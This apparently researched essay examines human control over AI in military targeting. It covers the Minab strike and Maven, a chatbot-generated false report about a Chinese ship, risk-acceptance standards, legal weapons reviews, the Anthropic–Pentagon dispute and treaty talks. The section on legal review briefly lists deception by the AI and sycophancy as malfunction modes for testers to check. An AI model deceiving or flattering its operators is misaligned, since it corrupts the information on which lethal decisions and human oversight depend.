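A similar mistake happened before Maven existed. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had misidentified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases used to check the target did not show the embassy's current location. At least one intelligence officer had raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. Removing AI would therefore not remove this danger. However, the embassy was the only target the CIA proposed in that campaign, while Centcom had to assess more than 1,000 targets in a few days.

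### The unpublished inquiry and the new checks

The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March 2026, and Bloomberg's sources said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites sources as saying that officials intended to delay publication until after the congressional elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force the report's release. In late November, after the elections, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site relaying The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike had still not been officially stated.

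The military has nevertheless changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom now uses AI more to verify intelligence. According to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting through a Russian news agency, Centcom added open-source data on where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven. AI will also check additional data on how a building is used. Some defence officials and experts warned privately that a similar strike was still quite likely.

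Palantir has added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and search for reasons to reject the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tools had already found some anomalies. Outsiders cannot judge how well the tools work without knowing how many bad records they missed.

### The Chinese ship

In another case from the same war, closer review stopped the action in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. All public information about the episode comes from CNN's anonymous sources.

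According to The Indian Express, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's cargo list, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the intelligence more closely and found the mistake. One source said the report had "almost started a war".

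AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. It is also unknown whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may matter little for accuracy, because a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

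This case gives some support to the argument for human approval. More experienced analysts had enough time to look at the underlying information, and someone had the power to call off the operation. But a person was also involved at the start and passed the mistake on. That analyst used AI to write the report, which made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence and probably made it harder for later readers to see that it needed checking.

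A single success does not show how often reviewers catch such mistakes. If they had missed this one, troops might have boarded the ship, found ordinary cargo and blamed a bad tip without learning that a chatbot was involved. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. A useful record would include errors discovered after somebody acted on them as well as those discovered before.

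### Meaningful human control

In all three cases people were involved before the decisive action, but they did not always have control. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 began using the term "meaningful human control" in the debate about autonomous weapons. It later argued that someone who simply presses a fire button when a computer indicates a target does not have such control.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when their own decision-making produces those actions and responds to reasons.

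Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the users want to spare schools, the presence of a school should change what the system does. Their second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

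Minab is a clear failure of tracking if the officials' account is right. The site had become a school, and an analyst had recorded changes there, but this did not affect the target list. It may still be possible to trace the strike to people who understood the risk, if commanders knowingly set aside warnings about old records. In the Tornado case, the crew apparently did not understand how easily the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile, so responsibility may lie more with those who set the criteria and designed the training.

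On this account, control does not require a person to approve each action, since an automatic emergency brake can satisfy both conditions without anyone approving each stop. Nor does approval guarantee control, because an officer may approve every target and still satisfy neither condition. This account improves on counting signatures because it focuses on whether the outcome would have been different if the target had been a school.

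The definition does not specify how reliable the response must be, so it leaves open whether a process that removes nine in ten schools from a target list tracks the facts well enough. People may also disagree about which reasons are relevant. A commander's wish to strike before the enemy can react is a reason, and it may conflict with the need to verify targets. An army could make the idea more precise by deciding how many missed schools would be too many, then putting known schools on practice target lists and counting how many the process fails to remove.

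### What people contribute

The best practical reason for keeping a human reviewer is that people can use information that nobody gave the system. Petrov did this when he doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles. An experienced analyst might doubt that a ship would openly list nuclear weapon parts among its cargo. Someone who knows the region may also notice that an answer is absurd.

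Analysts' intuition for finding rare exceptions may weaken if they stop using it. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from relying on this intuition. New analysts who have always worked with a chatbot may never develop it.

Many people also believe that a machine should not decide to kill a human being, even if it would make fewer mistakes, because a person must seriously consider the life at stake. Hurried approval does not meet this requirement, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name, as Lavender's users reportedly did, has hardly considered that person's life.

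Human approval can also unfairly shift blame from the organisation to the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A reviewer with three minutes per target could easily become one. The organisation could cite the reviewer's signature in its defence, even though it had given the reviewer no realistic chance of finding the mistake.

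### What machine checks could catch

Software may be better than people at some of the checking. It can compare every target with recent maps, school websites and satellite images without fatigue. Albergotti reports that computer vision tools can already search satellite images for changes, but that human reviewers would normally request such a search only after noticing an anomaly. If the software checked every target, no one would have to notice an anomaly first.

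Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are protected sites. An automated check flags 9 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990. At 30 minutes each, people can examine the 108 flagged targets in 54 hours, whereas the whole list would take 500. If they have good independent information and catch 8 of the 9, 2 protected sites remain on the target list. These figures are invented, but they show why even a check with many false alarms may be worth having.

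But a commander in a hurry might start ignoring the flags when 11 of every 12 are wrong. If CNN's account of Minab is correct, the Pentagon already had an automated warning about old records but no rule requiring commanders to act on it.

An automated check also must use different information from the system it checks. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, relaying The Intercept, reports that service members now use Maven and another AI tool to assess where civilians are, which specialist staff used to do. The open-source data that Centcom has reportedly added would make Maven a better check on its own proposals, because those data can conflict with the military database.

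People may also check less carefully once they know that software is checking too. In the earlier example, reviewers who caught 80% of 50 errors left 10. Suppose the army adds a tool that catches 60% of errors, and the reviewers, relying on it, now catch only 50%. If the reviewers and the tool miss errors independently, 50 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10 errors remain, as many as before. Some Centcom staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence without any clear reason to think it would, so they may have relaxed their own checks while Maven flagged nothing.

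## Who may accept the remaining risk, and under what rules

Some errors will get past any set of checks, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. In most armed forces, a named person of sufficient rank makes that decision officially by signing a document that describes the risk, and becomes answerable for it. The signature establishes who was supposed to look at the evidence and who could have refused, though it doesn't make the system safer.

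### Signing for the risk

American weapons programmes follow the Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012). Engineers grade each hazard (a condition that could lead to an accident) by severity and likelihood, then reduce the risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. No one may be exposed to the remaining risk until an official accepts it.

The most severe grade, "catastrophic", covers any accident that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. The table shows who accepts a catastrophic hazard. The percentages are examples from the standard's appendix, and the last column follows Pentagon rules quoted in a briefing published by NDIA (2015), an American defence industry association.

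| Likelihood | Example figure | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Remote | one in a million to 0.1% | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
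| Improbable | below one in a million | Medium | The manager of the single programme |

For high and serious risks, a representative of the people who will use the system must also agree, but nobody represents the civilians who live near its targets. The standard was written mainly for accidents to an army's own people and property, and it defines an accident as an event that causes unintentional harm. A mistaken strike on a school does not fit that definition neatly, because the crew meant to hit the building. In September 2023 the Pentagon issued an amended version, which DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, link to the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm. The 2012 scale also puts one death and 150 deaths in the same grade, so the same official would decide whether to accept either risk if the two were equally likely.

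### What a likelihood grade means for a learned system

Suppose a launcher's learned targeting software picks the wrong target once in 2,000 strikes, and each launcher makes about 100 strikes before the army retires it. The chance of a wrong target is 0.05% per strike, which is "remote" on the example figures, but the chance of at least one over the launcher's life is about 5%, which is "probable". Whether the risk goes to the service's top acquisition official or to a lower-ranking official therefore depends on which unit is used. An army with 1,000 such launchers should expect about 50 wrong strikes over their lifetimes, whichever unit is used.

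Programmes must document the numerical definitions they use. According to a 2014 NDIA briefing, the Air Force lets its programmes add numbers to the likelihood grades but not alter the severity grades. An official who sees only the word "remote" should ask what period or number of uses it refers to.

Testing would rarely justify the lower grade over a launcher's whole life. To show a lifetime chance below 0.1%, testers would have to show that fewer than one strike in 100,000 goes wrong. By the rule of three, this takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the grade would hold only in conditions like those of the trials.

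The Department of Defense concedes in the standard that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers therefore grade software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment, and must analyse it more thoroughly the more control it has. If software can kill someone and nobody can intervene in time, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth.

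A neural network meets the wording of this rule more easily than its purpose. Engineers can inspect the code that runs the network, but that code is short and general, and the network's behaviour depends on its parameters. If engineers leave any of the required analysis undone, they must record the risk as high. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares the case for accepting a high risk. That seems right for an opaque autonomous weapon, because it sends the decision to the most senior level without requiring anyone to invent a probability.

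Decision-support software that only supplies information to an operator may count as "influential", in which case engineers can skip the analysis of its design and code even if a mistake could kill someone. Skipping that analysis is reasonable when the operator can independently spot the mistake, but much harder to defend when reviewers have three minutes per target and consult the same faulty record as the software.

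The standard also ranks safeguards by how well they work, with removing the hazard through design first and procedures and training last. For accidents that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. Human approval of a target is a procedure, so an army that offers it as the only protection against a detector's errors is relying on the lowest-ranked kind of safeguard.

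A speaker at an NDIA conference in 2023 noted that the standard contained no guidance on machine learning. DeLuca and Vega report that by October 2024 a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition was one option. The GlobalSpec catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the September 2023 amendment as the current version.

### Legal review of new weapons

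An official cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful by accepting its safety risk. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. They must do this while developing or acquiring it. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. A state's own lawyers carry out the review and need not publish it, so outsiders seldom learn what evidence the lawyers had.

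Reviewers judge a weapon by its intended use. In his Lieber Institute article, Boothby explains that they need not consider circumstances in which nobody plans to use the weapon, but that a change of use requires new legal advice. A military with legal approval to use a detector in open desert therefore needs new advice before using it in a foggy town.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, rather than require reviewers to reject any AI system that is less than completely trustworthy. He suggests that national policy set thresholds based on each system's function and the consequences of failure. On his imagined scale from zero to ten, most uses of force would need a high or very high score, while a decision to go to war or to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten.

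This would usefully divide the work. Governments would decide how much risk is tolerable, and testers would find out whether a system stays within it. But a single score, such as overall accuracy, could hide the fact that a system performs poorly in fog. And no system whose outputs are estimates could deserve a ten, so requiring one would in effect ban all such systems.

Boothby also wants testers to have a list of everything that can make a system malfunction, including hacking, deception by the AI and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Testers would check for each fault and check that the system warns its operator when something is wrong. No such list can be complete for a learned system, but an incomplete one would still give a reviewer specific problems to ask about.

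Boothby applies the same reasoning to software that supports human decisions. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers such software, because a program that ranks targets is not obviously a weapon or a method of warfare. Boothby's approach makes more practical sense, because if a program's output largely determines what an army strikes, a review of the missile alone would miss the part most likely to go wrong.

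### The American rules

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them before fielding. Weapons that defend a base or ship under an operator's supervision are exempt if they do not target people. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review.

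The directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems such as Maven. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons", the directive's central term, means. Much depends on when target selection takes place. If an operator gives a drone pictures of three types of tank and sends it to search a valley, one official could say that the operator selected the targets and another that the drone did.

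The policy is also under revision. In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI in intelligence and war. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum calls for systems to be reliable and controllable and replaces President Biden's memorandum on the same subject. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, adds that the Pentagon had 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in early September, but it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

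The US military had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg saw the new text, and its account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, but it anticipates systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It suggests that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine's passages on autonomy concern future systems.

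Congress could make some of these rules harder to change by putting them in a statute, which the Pentagon could not rewrite as it can its own directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved provisions on the subject.

### Delay as a risk

In his AI strategy of January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also called for contracts that allow any lawful use of a supplier's AI.

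A memorandum Hegseth signed in September 2026 applies similar reasoning to weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Officials are to give interim approval when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The Pentagon's announcement, reposted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

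Delaying deployment can cause deaths. If drones kill two people a month at an undefended base, and another month of testing a counter-drone weapon would prevent an expected 0.5 deaths, the base should get the weapon now. Waiting is better when the weapon could hit airliners near a busy airport and no attack is under way. An official can tell these cases apart by estimating both risks, but not by following a general rule that speed matters more.

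The safety standard requires officials to document why they accept a risk, and the memorandum also requires them to document why they refuse one. An official who refuses a request must sign a written reason and send it to a central task force. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. A busy official may find approval easier to justify when the secretary is known to want speed.

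The definition of a material change matters a lot for a learned system. Retraining a detector changes its behaviour even if its name and hardware stay the same. If officials treat each retrained version as the same system, they accept a risk that nobody has measured.

Some officials can also set rules aside. The US Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy in 2026, and MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that its chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses. The officer must consult others, record the reasons and stay within the law. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that waivers need no independent review, have no expiry date and can stay hidden from Congress. An expiry date would be an easy improvement because it would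 force someone to look at the evidence again.

Accepting risk also requires records of what happens afterwards. Hehir (2026) argues for binding rules in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, and writes that the Pentagon could not determine whether AI had been used in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If so, no official could have reconsidered an approval in light of those deaths. Mondaq's *New AI incident reporting program proposed for DOD* describes a proposal in the House of Representatives for a military system for reporting AI incidents. The article also warns that contractors may share fewer unfinished models if they have to report vulnerabilities widely.

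### Britain and the European Union

Since 2022, British policy has opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (November 2024) explains how its staff should make AI dependable and assigns responsibility to designated senior officers. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that officials were considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

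A force that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. This is a serious argument about speed, but it is not evidence that the machine would choose correctly. Semafor notes that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the pilot. When a drone is already close to a trench full of soldiers, the alternative is often losing the drone without hitting a target, but over a town that may be the better outcome.

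The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, mainly because national security is legally the responsibility of the member states. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act can apply if an army lends its vehicle detector to the police for civilian law enforcement. European armies therefore follow national rules and international law, and the Act does not set a common standard of reliability for their weapons.

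### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to keep part of the decision for itself. It had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons would need safeguards that did not yet exist. He did not rule the weapons out for good, and said they might prove critical for national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. He also wrote that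 military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance, which he noted was illegal. He added that it would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. The next day, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and early court rulings that spring were mixed.

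The two sides were mostly answering different questions, Amodei about reliability and Hegseth about authority. Tests could support or refute Amodei's claim, but his statement gave no failure rates that outsiders could check. Anthropic could be right that its model was unfit for such weapons, and the Pentagon could also be right that elected governments should decide which weapons to use.

The Pentagon's case is strongest where a company might interfere during an operation. Commanders cannot rely on a tool if its owner may object halfway through, and voters cannot remove the company's chief executive. But a government's right to decide does not oblige a company to sell. Manufacturers routinely state the conditions under which they will vouch for a product. The official who accepts the risk needs that information, and suppliers may provide less of it if they expect to be punished for doing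 so.

Parnell's assurance also makes the dispute look more hypothetical than it was, because the revised doctrine that raised the possibility of completely autonomous systems was approved about two months later.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days. According to the contract language it published, the military may not use OpenAI's systems to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the clause referred to the rules in force when it signed. But Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve every strike, so the clause rules out less than Anthropic's terms did.

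### Limits that no official could waive

Some states and organisations want rules that no national official could set aside. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

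Better testing could in principle exempt a weapon from the ban on unpredictable weapons, which concerns reliability, but the ban on targeting people would apply however well the weapon performed. One reason for banning such targeting is that software may misread a person who is surrendering, wounded or carrying a rifle for reasons unrelated to the war. If that were the only reason, the ban would no longer be justified once a machine made fewer such mistakes than soldiers, and keeping it would lead to more civilian deaths. Many supporters also hold that a machine should never make the choice to target a person. Hehir adds that better systems create another danger, because people could use software that tells friend from foe to hunt down members of a chosen group.

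States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The chair of the convention's expert group told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted a report by consensus in September 2026. ThePrint reported that the draft under discussion in spring 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording could attract wide agreement partly because it does not specify how much control each context requires.

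The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press, relaying Reuters) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block one. Ukraine was among the states that supported or could accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, relaying the Guardian, although it is fighting a war in which such weapons are spreading.

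The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted in a UN committee in October to call for negotiations. Such a vote commits states to very little, so it does not show that they would sign a strict treaty.

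Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could negotiate one in a separate forum without the countries that object, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. But several European members have recently withdrawn from that treaty over the threat from Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count mines, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval today may not need it after a software update. A treaty could still influence what companies build and what allies are willing to operate together, even if it could not prevent cheating.

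### Nuclear launch

Governments come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political commitments without inspections, and future leaders could abandon them.

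The American rule rested partly on the framework that accompanied Biden's AI memorandum, which forbade agencies to use AI to remove humans from these steps. Edwards reports that Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and its associated guidance. The published summary of the new memorandum's four aims does not mention nuclear launch. The Pentagon may have kept the ban elsewhere, and a policy statement that Congress passed in 2024 still supports requiring human action to carry out a president's launch decision.

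The 2022 promise is broader than the agreement with China because it also covers the information that reaches the decision-maker. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still depend on a learned system to warn of an attack. With a few minutes to respond, a president who heard only that the system rated its own alert as highly reliable, as the Soviet system did in 1983, would have little reason to use the authority to refuse.
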